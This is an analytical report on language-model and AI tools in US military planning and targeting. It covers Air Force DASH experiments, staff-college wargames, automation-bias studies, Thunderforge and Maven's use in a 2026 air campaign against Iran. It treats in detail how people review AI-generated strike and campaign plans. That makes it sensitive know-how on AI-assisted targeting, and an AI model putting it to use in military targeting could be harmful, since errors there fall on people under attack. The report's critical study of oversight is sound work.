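None of these accounts describes a clear hallucination in any of the three sprints. For DASH-1, the Air Force reported only that machine errors were on par with human ones. The War Zone's headline about DASH-2 mentioned hallucinations, but in Claude's example the software left out information rather than inventing it. Captain Steven Mohan, one of the battle managers, told DefenseScoop that the tools sometimes gave inaccurate results or failed to recognise a message, which is too general to show whether they hallucinated.

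Ohlund said his team had observed no hallucinations during DASH-3. Henley defines hallucinations as incorrect or irrelevant outputs, which might well include the 3% of the best tool's plans that were not viable. Ohlund presumably meant something narrower, such as invented facts. The strength of his evidence also depends on how many outputs his team examined and how closely, which the Air Force hasn't made public.

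An omission can be harder to catch than an invention. A reviewer can look up a weapon to see whether it exists, but has to think of cloud to notice that a plan ignores it. The results of DASH-3 don't show that the developers had solved this problem. The simulation could not fully include weather, so organisers manually announced effects such as closed airfields. Responding to a closed airfield is a different test from asking whether a sensor can see through cloud. Lieutenant Colonel Shawn Finney, who commanded the host squadron, told SIGNAL Media that weather was an important part of the experiment, while Ohlund told Henley it was not a primary focus.

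### Checking 300 options

More than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems come to roughly 300 per problem. If a battle manager needed one minute to check each, reviewing the options for a single problem would take

$$300\times1\text{ minute}=5\text{ hours}$$

and reviewing all 20 problems would take 100 hours. The minute is an invented figure, and a careful check of fuel, weather and targets could take longer. If 70% of the options are valid, 90 of the 300 are not, and the battle manager doesn't know which.

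| Share valid | Invalid options among 300 | Chance that three options picked at random are all valid |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 90 | 34% |
| 90% | 30 | 73% |
| 97% | 9 | 91% |

A commander needs one good plan and perhaps two alternatives, so nobody has to read all 300. Ohlund argues that exploring many plans and executing only some keeps options open as the situation changes. If a tanker turns back, for example, the software may already have a plan that doesn't need it. The practical problem is shortening the list without losing the good plans or keeping the bad ones.

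Ranking the options is the quickest way to reduce checking time, and the DASH-2 tools already did it. A battle manager who checks only the top three options needs three minutes instead of five hours. If the ranking is good, those three will be valid much more often than three picked at random. But the software usually ranks plans with the same information it used to write them, so missing information can push a bad plan to the top. Suppose an infrared-guided bomb could reach the coastal radar in ten minutes and a radar-guided missile in 25. Software that doesn't account for the cloud will put the bomb first because it is faster. The ranking also depends on how somebody translated the commander's intent into weights, and an excellent but unusual plan may be ranked fortieth and never checked.

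Automatic rule checks could remove many invalid options before a person sees them, and would take almost no human time. A separate program could reject any option that uses an aircraft without enough fuel to return, or an infrared-guided weapon when the forecast shows cloud over the target. Suppose these checks catch 80% of the 90 invalid options and never reject a valid one. They would remove 72 and leave 18 among the remaining 228, so the share of invalid options would fall from 30% to about 8%.

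The remaining 18 would be the difficult ones, because they break rules that nobody wrote down or that depend on wrong data. If the forecast is six hours old, for example, the cloud check will approve a plan for a sky that has since changed. Strict rules can also reject a good plan, such as one in which an aircraft lacks the fuel to return to its own base but could land at an ally's. A reviewer who knows that the software has checked everything may also look less carefully.

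In sampling, a person checks a random selection to estimate how reliable the whole list is. A battle manager could check 30 of the 300 options in half an hour. If nine were invalid, the best estimate would be that 30% of the whole list was invalid, give or take about 16 percentage points. Sampling would help the Air Force decide whether to use a tool, or notice that it had become worse after an update, but it would not show whether the plan a commander is about to approve is sound.

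Sampling also tends to miss rare errors. If three of the 300 plans would send a bomber into the path of friendly missiles, a sample of 30 would contain none of them 73% of the time. Reviewers should therefore look directly for the most dangerous kinds of error, even if they are rare.

These methods work better together. Rules could remove the obvious failures, ranking could pick a few different plans from the rest, and a person could then spend several minutes on each. Staff could later sample the rejected and low-ranked plans to find mistakes in the rules and the ranking. Three plans at five minutes each would take 15 minutes, almost as long as people in DASH-2 needed to write three plans of their own. The gain would then be more in the quality and range of the options than in speed.

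The range of options is a benefit. Staff Sergeant Jacob Mucheberger, a battle manager in DASH-2, told DefenseScoop that for a reconnaissance task he automatically thinks of an aircraft, when a satellite might do the job without putting a crew in danger. He also said that he lacks the training to make full use of other services' systems. Review is therefore harder than the arithmetic implies, because he is least able to check the options he would not have thought of himself. A specialist in space operations could check them, but would have to be available within the same few minutes.

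### Longer chains in 2026

Ohlund told Breaking Defense that none of the DASH-3 tools was ready for operational use, and that generating courses of action is only one of 13 steps towards a plan that a unit can execute. In May 2026 the Air Force began to join the steps together in its next experiment, which linked tools for the three DASH tasks and used different companies' software at each step. For example, the tool that recommended bombing the radar passed its result to a tool that chose the weapon.

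Errors can accumulate in such a chain. If each of the three tools is independently right 90% of the time and any error spoils the plan, only about 73% of plans are sound. A later tool could catch an earlier one's mistake, but only if its developers designed it to. A person who sees only the finished plan also has to work out which tool went wrong.

Captain Adam Sochia, a battle manager, said that one tasking had taken his team 50 minutes to an hour a week earlier, and that with the software they could do five or six. By then his team also had a week's practice. DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* reported that data analysis was still under way and that early trends resembled those of the previous sprints.

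In a later sprint, software measured each run in real time, with and without the companies' tools, according to Henley's *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration*. The Air Force therefore has more detailed data than it did in 2025, but Henley gives no error rate for the tools or the people who used them.

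## Language models on planning teams at military colleges

Officers at military colleges can make planning mistakes without real consequences, so several colleges have tried language models in their exercises. *How Large-Language Models Can Revolutionize Military Planning* (Jensen and Tadross, 2023) describes an early attempt. A volunteer team from Scale AI, an American AI company, built a model called Hermes for students at the Marine Corps' School of Advanced Warfighting, who had to plan how to deter an adversary short of war. The team gave the model doctrine, public intelligence and academic work on deterrence, taught the students how to question it, and recorded their questions.

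The students asked about regional economies, elections and Chinese infrastructure projects, and about how an enemy would use its submarines. Jensen and Tadross thought Hermes was outstanding on doctrine. They noted that language models struggle with distances and counting, and wanted later versions to handle map symbols. They don't say how many students took part, and they report no comparison group or measure of the plans' quality. Tadross managed Scale AI's defence accounts.

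Officers now build their own assistants on Vantage, an Army data platform from Palantir. At the U.S. Army Command and General Staff College, which prepares mid-career officers for staff work, a language model has played the role of the higher headquarters in a final exercise, according to Small Wars Journal's *AI as a Higher Headquarters* (2026). A few experiments have a comparison group, though Scale AI itself concedes that pilots have produced "too little comparative evidence" to guide doctrine. Most accounts come from the instructors and students who ran the exercises, and the models they used are older than those of autumn 2026.

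### Good text and missing maps

The clearest comparison at the Command and General Staff College is of mission analysis, the second of the seven planning steps. Thad Weist, an instructor, and Major Skyler Kepley, a student, describe it in *Enhancing Mission Analysis* (Small Wars Journal, 2026). Fourteen students analysed a mission in the usual way, with minimal help from AI. Two others built AI agents on Vantage, using models equivalent to OpenAI's GPT-4.1, and produced a parallel briefing.

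The pair divided the work among four agents. The first read the whole order and the relevant doctrine and listed facts, assumptions, tasks, shortages and risks. The second received only the intelligence material and described the terrain and the enemy's likely actions. The third combined their outputs into a timeline, a problem statement, a mission statement and criteria for comparing plans. The fourth turned everything into slides.

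The staff took about five hours according to the article, though the times it lists add up to five and a half. The pair took two hours, including one to set up the agents. If all fourteen students on the staff worked for the full five and a half hours, they spent 77 person-hours, compared with four for the pair. But the staff's total includes half an hour of rehearsal, and no separate time is listed for the pair to check what the agents wrote.

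The agents did best at condensing long documents. Weist and Kepley found the agents' problem and mission statements clearer and shorter than the staff's, and their task lists about as solid. The agents failed at maps. The intelligence agent could describe obstacles and enemy positions, and even explain how to draw them, but it produced no drawing. Commanders need the drawing because it shows at a glance whether two units will meet on the same road. The agents also left out some risk assessments, which Weist and Kepley attribute to gaps in the agents' instructions.

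The article rates the AI briefing as 60% equivalent to the staff's, or 90% without the slides that depend on graphics. The intelligence part, which needs the most maps, scored 30%. If the total is a simple average and the graphic slides also scored about 30%, they must have made up half of the briefing:

$$0.5\times0.9+0.5\times0.3=0.6$$

A score of 100% means an exact match with what the students produced, so a mission statement better than theirs would score lower, and a mistake that both teams made would raise the score. Nobody outside the experiment seems to have rated the briefings. The figures therefore show how closely two officers with software could imitate the work of fourteen without it. The match is impressive, but it doesn't show whether either analysis was right.

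### Who decides what is realistic

Weist, Kepley and Major Braxton Musgrove also used a model to umpire a wargame, as they describe in *Accelerating Decision-Making* (Small Wars Journal). The staff entered its moves, and the model, again similar to GPT-4.1, worked out the enemy's reaction and the losses on both sides. It could refer to manuals, the operation order and handbooks on each side's capabilities. No second staff played the wargame without AI for comparison.

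For the first course of action, the team described every friendly move in detail, and the results kept favouring the friendly side. For the second, it ran two agents in parallel, one with the detailed description and one with only the main effort and key tasks. The team found the simpler version far more realistic. It concluded that too much detail had stopped the model from weighing all the factors. Another explanation is that language models tend to produce results that fit whatever takes up most of the prompt, and a page about friendly strengths mostly supports a friendly win.

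In one turn, three friendly companies had to pin down more than five enemy companies. The model's result left the friendly force at 75% of its strength and the enemy at 40%. The officers thought this was too optimistic and asked for an explanation. The model's answer cited air support and artillery, which the officers had unconsciously treated as marginal. When they reran the turn, friendly strength fell to 65% with marginal artillery, 70% with marginal air support, and 55% with both marginal.

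The figures moved in a sensible direction, but this doesn't prove that the model's logic was sound, although the article says it does. A model given the words "marginal artillery" will probably produce a lower number whether or not it has calculated anything. The team doesn't report running any variation more than once, so part of a five-point difference could be chance. The staff still benefited, because they discovered an assumption they hadn't known they were making, which would have been useful even if the 75% figure was wrong.

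The episode also weakens the finding about prompts. The officers relied on their own judgement when they called the simpler version more realistic, and they decided that they had judged wrongly on this turn. Without a real battle or a tested simulation for comparison, nobody could say which of the two to believe.

A larger game followed on 12 November 2025, with 32 students in two groups and a fictional joint force in the Indo-Pacific. Two instructors and four students describe it in Small Wars Journal's *AI-Enabled Wargaming at the U.S. Army Command and General Staff College*. The two groups completed nine turns in total in under three hours, while teams without AI completed at most two. The article claims a fivefold gain, but if each group played its own game, they averaged 4.5 turns and the gain was a little over twofold.

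In the sixth turn, the model reported that a staging base was short of fuel, which the supply planners had not noticed. But the officers had to correct the model repeatedly. They raised the enemy's lethality when it underestimated the density of missile salvoes, and made it leave supply units in place unless somebody had ordered them to move. Because the model handled distances poorly, they had given it a map grid with numbered squares.

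Each turn produced 800 to 1,200 words, which the officers checked in huddles of 60 to 90 seconds. At 250 words a minute, a person can read 375 words in 90 seconds. The officers may have divided up the text or read it beforehand, since a whole turn took 15 to 25 minutes. The article also claims that each turn contained hundreds of random simulations, making nine turns equivalent to 900. It doesn't describe any software for running them, and a language model can write a convincing table of probabilities without simulating anything.

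The model supplied the enemy's reactions in both wargames, and neither account describes a human opponent trying to defeat the plan. Such an opponent would have looked for weaknesses that both the planners and the model had missed.

### Expertise the team lacks

Planning teams often lack a specialist, and language models seem to help when they do. Chapa and Cantu (2025) report in *Human-Machine Planning* that a few students at the Marine Corps' Command and Staff College had a language model in four of the five planning exercises of 2024–25. The software could work with different models, and the article doesn't identify which the students used. An artillery officer told Chapa and Cantu that he was much keener to use it when the exercise made him a supply or information planner than in his own field, where he expected it to tell him little he didn't know. In the year's last and largest exercise,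 more students worked in their own specialities, and they often found the model's answers redundant.

*Designing AI Integration* (Noll and McConnell, 2026) describes how a staff group in Kansas with no intelligence officer used Claude, a commercial model from Anthropic, in an exercise on collecting intelligence. The students had to decide from 40 scripted messages which of five courses of action the enemy was following. They gave Claude the scenario, templates for the usual intelligence products, and instructions to cite its sources and ask when something was unclear. Claude related each message to the earlier ones and updated its assessment.

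By the end, Claude put the probability of an envelopment in one sector at 60 to 65%, and of a breakthrough in another at 30 to 35%. The students gave more weight than Claude to the heavy bridging equipment in the second sector, because an army seldom brings that much just to keep its opponent busy. They kept Claude's assessment as a contrary view and argued against it. Noll and McConnell don't say which course the enemy was following, so readers can't tell whose assessment was better.

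Like the Air Force's battle managers, the students were least able to check advice from outside their own field. This is less of a risk when a model directs non-specialists to something they can check than when it gives them a conclusion. Once the model had pointed to the fuel shortage, any officer could confirm it by dividing the stock by the daily consumption, but no similar calculation could confirm what the bridging equipment meant.

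### Widening and narrowing

Surveys and the vendor's usage data showed that students were far more likely to use the model early in planning, especially during mission analysis. Chapa and Cantu explain their students' habits with a distinction from research on creativity between divergent thinking, which produces new ideas, and convergent thinking, which sorts them and works towards a choice. A staff does both throughout, but mission analysis involves a lot of divergent thinking, while comparing courses of action involves a lot of convergent thinking.

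A model is probably more useful for widening the options than for narrowing them, because the staff can easily discard bad ideas when widening. If a model suggests 20 enemy reactions to a river crossing and 15 are silly, the staff crosses those out and keeps five, one of which may be new. When the staff narrows the options, a single error can ruin the result. Narrowing also requires knowing how much risk the commander will accept, which is often not in any document.

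The Marine data support this less strongly than they appear to, because they record how much students used the tool and not how good the ideas were. Mission analysis also comes early in the process, when the tool was still new to students, and many soon became frustrated because they couldn't get from a question to a usable product. Others found it easier to ask the person next to them. Those who kept using the model in later steps rated its answers higher than before, perhaps because only the more skilled users had persisted. Chapa and Cantu recommend fixed points in the process at which a team must compare its work with the model's, along with prepared prompts and coaching.

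A model can also narrow a team's options when the team wants to widen them. *AI Command and Staff* (Wilcox and Metcalf, 2026) describes an exercise at the U.S. Army War College on 18 July 2025, part of a course for theatre army staffs. One team had Donovan, a Scale AI system that ran OpenAI's GPT-4o on a classified network. The organisers at first discouraged the team from using it. As soon as they allowed it, the team asked Donovan for solutions, and its proposal looked sound but did not account for limits on resources.

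Thirty minutes into the game, the players realised that the plan couldn't work, but one still defended it, saying, "The machine said it was okay." Wilcox and Metcalf believe that the delay nearly made the team lose. They call the effect anchoring, people's tendency to stay too close to the first answer they see. The team had asked for one solution when it needed several. Asking for five different approaches, each with its main weakness, might have done less harm.

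Their other example is a crisis exercise on 1 July 2025 in which new Army strategists had to propose a response to a Chinese cyber-attack. None of the students mentioned Taiwan, and Donovan's output didn't either. Wilcox and Metcalf conclude that language models can't reason abductively, by which they mean making inferences about an unprecedented situation, and that no amount of prompting would help.

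The example is weak support for so broad a claim. Public writing about conflict between China and the United States mentions Taiwan constantly, so a model could bring it up from its training data alone. More likely, Donovan answered the question it was given, and nobody asked which regional interests the proposal had left out. The practical lesson still holds, because a team won't ask about something it doesn't know it has forgotten. Wilcox and Metcalf describe their evidence as anecdotal and don't say how many players there were. *Responsibly Pursuing Generative Artificial Intelligence (GenAI) for the War Fighter* (Wilcox and Pfaff, 2025) lists a lack of computational and geospatial reasoning among Donovan's other weaknesses.

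### Fourteen threats in ten minutes

A British laboratory study, *Evaluating an LLM-based Course-of-Action-Analysis assistant for simulated tactical decision-making* (Price, Coutino and colleagues, 2025), measured much more than the college exercises, which measured little besides time and the number of turns. The researchers worked at CAE, a simulation company, and at Dstl, the British defence ministry's research laboratory. Their participants were ten CAE employees with no military experience.

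Each participant had to protect a sensitive site in a simulation, with one drone, one patrol boat, one security guard, one armed unit and one emergency vehicle. Threats such as intruders and false alarms appeared on a map. The participant sent a unit to investigate each one and then the right unit to resolve it. Everyone did four ten-minute rounds, with five or fourteen threats, and with or without an AI assistant. The order varied to cancel out the effect of practice.

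The assistant used three OpenAI models. One wrote an overall plan at the start, a faster one suggested the next step whenever something changed, and a third answered typed questions. All the advice appeared as text in a window beside the map.

| Average result | 5 threats, alone | 5 threats, with AI | 14 threats, alone | 14 threats, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threats investigated | 100% | 96% | 83.6% | 67.1% |
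| Threats resolved | 80% | 76% | 42.1% | 41.4% |
| Seconds until investigation | 40.7 | 47.5 | 73.3 | 73.1 |
| Seconds looking at the simulation | 362.5 | 269.1 | 386.3 | 312.3 |
| Workload score (0 to 100) | 38.6 | 50.9 | 65.9 | 70.7 |

The assistant improved none of these results. With fourteen threats, participants with the assistant investigated about two fewer than those without it, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. The differences in threats resolved, speed and overall workload could be due to chance. Eye-tracking showed that participants spent about a fifth of their time looking at the assistant, which left less time to watch the map and may explain the results. They typed only about one real question per session.

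Most of the advice seemed credible to Price and colleagues, so bad suggestions were probably not the main problem. However, the assistant placed the main entrance on the north side, where there was water, and confirmed that more armed units were available when there was only one. Users also gave it a lower overall rating when the task became harder, which is when they would most need it.

The study provides little evidence about how trained planners would use such advice with several hours and a difficult problem. The task was simple enough to do without advice, the participants were new to it, and the assistant didn't know where the units were. A highlighted unit on the map would also have taken less time to read than a paragraph. But the result should worry anyone who wants to add a text window to a busy headquarters, since even correct advice can take more attention than it saves.

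### Following wrong advice

The player at the War College who trusted Donovan over his team seemed to show automation bias. Researchers distinguish errors of commission, in which people follow a wrong recommendation, from errors of omission, in which people fail to act because the machine raised no alarm. The reverse problem is algorithm aversion, in which people reject a machine's advice even though they have reason to think it is better than their own judgement.

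*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports the largest experiment with a military task, a survey of 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants saw an aircraft for a few seconds and had to decide from the shape of its wings and tail whether it was friendly. They then received a recommendation, randomly right or wrong, from an AI system or a human analyst, and could change their answer. In some rounds the adviser had "undergone extensive testing and training", and in others it was still in testing.

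People with a middling background in AI relied on it most. They changed their answer after its advice 25% of the time, compared with about 20% for those with the least background and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn think that a little knowledge makes people overconfident. *US Army Command and General Staff College leads AI integration* (Hauck, 2026) reports that students received a two-hour introduction to AI before the November wargame. If Horowitz and Kahn are right, that introduction could leave some students with the level of knowledge at which people are most likely to follow AI advice.

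These percentages count every change of answer, including sensible ones, so they measure reliance more than bias. Part of that reliance was deference to advice in general, since people changed their answers more often for a well-tested human analyst than for a well-tested AI.

In May 2025, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 members of the public from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university (*What is Human in Judgment?*, 2026). Across all the easier rounds with AI advice, whether the advice was right or wrong, the cadets switched to a wrong recommendation 3.9% of the time and the public 9.0%. When the advice was wrong, the cadets switched to it an estimated 8.3% of the time and the public 18.2%, after adjustment for differences such as age, trust in AI and skill in the practice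 rounds.

The cadets also took better account of how well the adviser had been tested. They changed their answers almost twice as often for a well-tested adviser as for an untested one, while the young civilians hardly distinguished between the two. Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and training with AI may explain the difference, but their study's design can't prove it. The cadets volunteered for a small amount of course credit, and fewer than half of those invited took part. The public had answered in 2022, before most people had used a chatbot.

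Both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of rounds, which would be a bigger problem than following wrong advice. This figure probably overstates their distrust. Kahn and colleagues say that they counted only advice that contradicted a person's first answer. But the cadets' 516 rounds are close to the total number of easy rounds with AI advice that the design would produce:

$$236\times5\times\tfrac{4}{9}\approx524$$

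The count therefore seems to include rounds in which correct advice merely confirmed a correct answer, so there was nothing to change.

The cadets' low error rate may not carry over to a planning staff. They could check an aircraft against three features in seconds, which nobody can do with a thousand words on enemy logistics. The advice was also wrong half the time. Kahn and colleagues cite a review that found people make more such errors when automation is constantly accurate than when its accuracy varies. Better models could therefore make officers less likely to catch the mistakes that remain.

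### Learning to plan by drafting

Critics fear that officers who let a model draft their estimates will never learn to plan. Wilcox and Metcalf warn that routine use can erode the judgement that professionals build over a career. Delaporte (2026), in *Training as the Key Proving Ground for AI Enablement*, considers less experienced users most at risk of dependence. Weist and Kepley concede that a model's tidy text can hide disagreements that a human staff would have aired.

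They reply that officers form their judgement through other work. If software condenses the order, the staff has more time for the harder work of framing the problem, arguing about it and weighing the ethical questions. The experience of Noll and McConnell's students partly supports this. The students spent their time arguing with Claude about what the messages meant instead of typing them into a table, and had to explain why they thought it was wrong.

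As with situation reports, the reply is convincing for compiling information but much less so for assessment. The agents in the mission analysis experiment also did some of the assessment, by listing assumptions, risks and implied tasks (those an order requires without stating them). For example, an order to seize a town across a river implies that the brigade will need a way to cross. An officer who reads this in a finished list may agree and learn nothing, whereas missing it once and hearing about it from an instructor teaches the officer to look for it next time.

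The experiments can't settle whether officers will catch a model's errors, because the people checking the models had learned to plan without them. The students in Kansas were mostly majors and senior captains with years of service. They could spot an implausible casualty figure, but lieutenants who will have used a model from their first exercise may not be able to. None of the colleges has reported how students plan after they lose access to the model.

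A college could test within a year whether drafting with a language model weakens students' planning skills. For one term, half of its staff groups could draft with a model while the other half drafted by hand, and then both halves could plan a new operation unaided. The college could also give every student a finished plan with ten deliberate mistakes and count how many each student found. If the students who had used the model did as well as the others on both tests, there would be much less reason to worry about lost skill. If they planned as well but found fewer mistakes, they would be worse at checking plans, which is the task left to them when a model does the drafting.

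## Thunderforge and Maven in operational headquarters

A failed plan is more dangerous in the headquarters that would run a war in the Pacific or Europe than in a military college. The Pentagon is bringing language models into these headquarters through two main programmes. Thunderforge is an experimental system for drafting and testing war plans. Maven Smart System, which also hosts the Marines' ODIN, is in daily use. American forces used it to find and strike targets in the 2026 war with Iran.

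### Software agents for war plans

The Defense Innovation Unit, which brings commercial technology into the Pentagon, announced Thunderforge in March 2025. Its first users are Indo-Pacific Command and European Command. A plan at this level covers a whole campaign and can take up to two years to write, according to Scale AI's *The Agentic Revolution in War* (2026). Much of the work is finding data. According to Breaking Defense's *AI for war plans*, staff officers spend hundreds of hours collecting readiness reports, transport timetables, port capacities and stocks of spare parts from ageing computer systems that don't work together.

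The military asked for software that would cover most of the planning process, according to DefenseScoop's *Combatant commands to get new generative AI tech for operational planning, wargaming*. In a hypothetical task, a command has to supply an island with two ports.

1. Reading. The software summarises intelligence, port surveys and stock lists, and points out connections, such as two units that are counting on the same cargo ship.
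2. Drafting. It writes a first version of the operation plan, of a shorter concept plan or of the orders.
3. Criticising. Several agents examine the draft from different points of view, such as air, sea and cyber, and flag weaknesses the planners may have missed.
4. Simulating. The software plays out each course of action against an enemy.
5. Comparing. It lists the advantages, disadvantages and risks of each course of action.

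Scale AI leads the project and builds the agents. According to Scale AI's *Introducing Thunderforge* (2025), Microsoft provides language models, and Anduril, a defence technology company, connects Scale AI's software to Lattice, Anduril's modelling and simulation platform. The Pentagon did not say how much it was paying.

The new part of the design is the link between the agents and the simulations. At present, specialist analysts run the Pentagon's hundreds of simulation models. A run can take days and the results are hard to interpret, so simulation is often the first step staffs drop in a crisis. With Thunderforge, a planner would ask in ordinary words what happens if the enemy closes the island's northern port. One agent would turn the question into simulation inputs and start the run, and another would report the results. Further agents could then change a variable, such as the number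 of ships, and run the simulation again. One of the first simulations Scale AI connected is SAFE-SiM, a DARPA program that models missions from the seabed to space faster than real time.

Testing a language model's plans in a simulation addresses one of the model's weaknesses. Bryce Goodman, who leads Thunderforge, concedes that a model might present a convincing plan that sends a warship through Australia, according to an IEEE Spectrum article excerpted in beSpacific's *Thunderforge Brings AI Agents to Wargames*. A simulation that includes coastlines would stop the ship. Washington Technology's *Agentic-AI tools aims to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’* (2026) summarises a theoretical argument for caution from Vishal Sikka, a former head of the software company SAP. He argues that a language model can do only a limited amount of computation for each token, so it can't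 reliably solve a problem that needs more computation than its tokens allow. His argument applies much less to a system that hands the calculation to other software, though the model still has to choose the inputs and describe the outputs correctly.

Scale AI expects planners to run thousands or even hundreds of thousands of variations. More runs reduce the effect of chance but not of a wrong assumption. Suppose the simulation assumes that the ports unload ships too quickly, and so overstates the share of supplies delivered by 15 percentage points, while single runs vary by 20 points. The typical error of the average after $n$ runs is then

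$$\sqrt{15^2+\frac{20^2}{n}}$$

This is about 15.1 points after 100 runs and 15.0 after 100,000. The extra runs would make the planner's answer more precise but barely more accurate. An analyst who knows the model might recognise the bad assumption, but the new interface is meant to let planners work without an analyst. Scale AI argues that analysts would have more time for harder problems. The outcome probably depends on whether those problems include reviewing the agents' simulations.

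### Pacific Sentry and the 36% claim

Indo-Pacific Command first planned to use Thunderforge in the second half of Pacific Sentry 2025, according to Defense One's *INDOPACOM brings AI to wargaming exercise* (2025). In this annual exercise, the headquarters and its subordinate commands fight a simulated enemy, and success helps the subordinate commands get certified as combat-ready. Bob Stephenson, the command's director of requirements and resources, said that the staff had already used available AI tools in one exercise and would now add Thunderforge's simulations and assessment of courses of action. IEEE Spectrum reported that the command tested some of Thunderforge's functions in a June tabletop exercise, which may have been the same event or a later one.

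Neither the command nor Scale AI seems to have published how well the agents performed, how often planners rejected their advice, or whether the resulting plans were better. In January 2026 Scale AI wrote that testing was under way at both commands. It described plans that update themselves from live sensor data as a future capability.

The most specific claim about the benefits comes from an advertisement on a sponsored Defense One page, Scale AI's *Test More Courses of Action (COAs) and Plan 36% Faster*. The company promises to cut strategic and operational planning time by 36% and offers readers who register an eBook with "real-world results" from Thunderforge. The advertisement gives no baseline, number of plans or method, and no independent measurement supporting the figure seems to be public.

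The figure could mean very different things. If it applies to the whole of a two-year process, it would save almost nine months. If it applies only to drafting, and drafting takes a quarter of the time, the whole process would be 9% faster:

$$0.25\times0.36=0.09$$

The two commands could measure Thunderforge's effect by giving similar planning tasks to staffs with and without it, and timing both from the arrival of the order to the commander's approval. Reviewers could then rate the plans without knowing which staff had used the software.

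### From a data feed to a strike option

Maven is much further along. The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 to bring AI to its forces, initially to analyse drone video. Google withdrew in 2018 after employees protested, and Palantir became the main contractor. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, is the fullest public account of how the software works. It is based partly on unpublished Palantir documents and on interviews in Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven*. In a strike, the work goes roughly as follows.

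1. Data arrives from satellites, drones, radar, intercepted signals and documents. Central Command, which runs operations in the Middle East, used 179 sources in 2024.
2. Image recognition searches pictures and video for objects such as vehicles, and draws a yellow box around each possible target. A person can confirm or correct the label.
3. The software shows the detections on one map, with information about friendly forces and civilians.
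4. When a user selects a target, a separate program proposes and ranks aircraft or weapons that could attack it. The user can compare them by distance, fuel and time to strike.
5. The user picks one and orders the strike, then watches the effect through drones or other sensors.

None of these steps requires a language model. Sandboxx's *Maven AI, which is revolutionizing how the US military engages targets* reports that the image recognition uses convolutional neural networks, a common design for finding patterns in pictures, and calls the matching program the AI Asset Tasking Recommender. Like the tools in DASH-2, this program pairs weapons with targets.

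Most of the gain may come from putting the data in one place. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who founded Project Maven, said people used to spend 97% of their time gathering data and 3% analysing it. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said the same work previously took eight or nine systems, and people moved detections between them by hand.

The best-known measure of Maven's effect comes from exercises by the 18th Airborne Corps in 2023 and 2024. A targeting cell of about 20 people matched the performance of a cell of more than 2,000 in the 2003 invasion of Iraq, according to an assessment CSIS quotes. CSIS doesn't explain how the assessors defined performance. If they counted targets processed, the result shows that far fewer people can process the same number, but not that they chose them equally well. An exercise also has fewer surprises than an invasion.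 CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, thinks similar tools could speed up ammunition resupply and the 72-hour cycle for planning daily air sorties, but that both uses would bring new risks.

### Where the language model sits

Palantir's Artificial Intelligence Platform connects language models to Maven's data and tools. One tool analyses documents that users upload. Another provides assistants with access to an organisation's own information, and a third lets staff build functions around a language model without writing code. A language model also helps officers search the rules on what intelligence they may share with allies.

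The more ambitious uses are closer to planning. Sean Batir, a former chief technology officer for Maven at the NGA, told Manson that language models can help analysts interpret an enemy's intent, suggest courses of action, and find patterns over time in thousands of detections. In a 2023 Palantir demonstration of planned functions, an analyst asked an assistant about the battlefield, received several proposed courses of action, and took steps to carry one out in the same window. In March 2026 Palantir described an assistant that received detections from drone sensors and recommended next steps.

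An anonymous NGA official told Manson that language models make targeting five times as fast, on top of a tenfold gain from image recognition. CSIS reports no test supporting either number. If the two gains multiply, targeting would be fifty times as fast, which seems unlikely for a whole process that depends on legal review, aircraft and weather.

Maven's language models also write something close to a situation report. Vincent (2026) reported in *Tech expert ‘embeds’ prototyped dozens of apps alongside Transcom operators* that during the war with Iran, US Transportation Command, which moves troops and cargo worldwide, put programmers on the floor of its operations centre. They built about 33 applications in two weeks, and Ryan Samuelson, the command's chief data and AI officer, wanted a working version of each within 24 hours. One tool read State Department cables and summarised those likely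 to affect the command, such as cables reporting that a country had restricted overflights. Another let the commander ask each morning what had happened in the past 24 hours, and in about 15 seconds it summarised the movements and how many had been late. Samuelson said four or five people used to spend hours on the same job.

The count of late aircraft is easy to check because it comes from records in Maven. The selection of cables is much harder to check, because an adviser who reads only the summaries won't know about a cable that the tool wrongly left out. A tool built in a day also can't have had much testing. Samuelson gave no error rate for either tool, though his staff could have estimated one for the cable tool from a sample of the cables it rejected.

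Maven grew from more than 20,000 users in May 2025 to more than 100,000 by September 2026, according to Harper's *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (2026). In June 2026 the Pentagon added Agent Network, a tool whose agents continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and are meant to give commanders options "within seconds". According to the Department of War's release, *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*, Agent Network will not select or strike targets autonomously. A Pentagon security official outside the project told Washington Technology that keeping track of how every agent performs is a major challenge.

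### The air war against Iran

The United States began Operation Epic Fury, its air and missile campaign against Iran, on 28 February 2026. Terrill reported that defence officials said they used Maven to identify and bomb more than 2,000 targets in the first 96 hours. They also said the system processes about 6 million pages of text a day. Stanley later gave a figure of 13,000 targets in 38 days, according to Breaking Defense (2026). Defense One's *INDOPACOM was all in on Anthropic. Now it’s working to adjust* (2026) quotes Stephenson, who spoke in March of about 1,000 "fires" a day. CSIS put the pace after three weeks at 300 to 500 targets a day, according to Al-Monitor (2026).

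| Period | Targets | Average per day | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| First 24 hours | More than 1,000 | More than 1,000 | CSIS |
| First 96 hours | More than 2,000 | About 500 | Defence officials |
| After three weeks | Not given | 300 to 500 | CSIS |
| All 38 days | 13,000 | About 340 | Stanley |

The figures are consistent if the campaign opened with a very large attack and then slowed. Stephenson's figure of 1,000 a day is higher than the rest, perhaps because forces often fire several weapons at one target.

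It is less clear how much of this pace is due to AI. CSIS says the first day's total was ten times what was possible before Maven, but strikes also need aircraft, missiles, tankers and crews, which the United States had gathered before the war. Mark Montgomery, a retired admiral at the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, said in CBS News' *How the military is using AI in war* that the country could have fought without AI, though this would have been "less desirable". Officials have published how much Maven was used but not how often it was wrong, and the Pentagon and Palantir declined to comment to Al-Monitor on how well it performed.

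The amount of text shows how far people had to rely on the software's selection. At two minutes a page, a person reads 240 pages in eight hours, so reading 6 million pages would take

$$\frac{6{,}000{,}000}{240}=25{,}000\text{ people}$$

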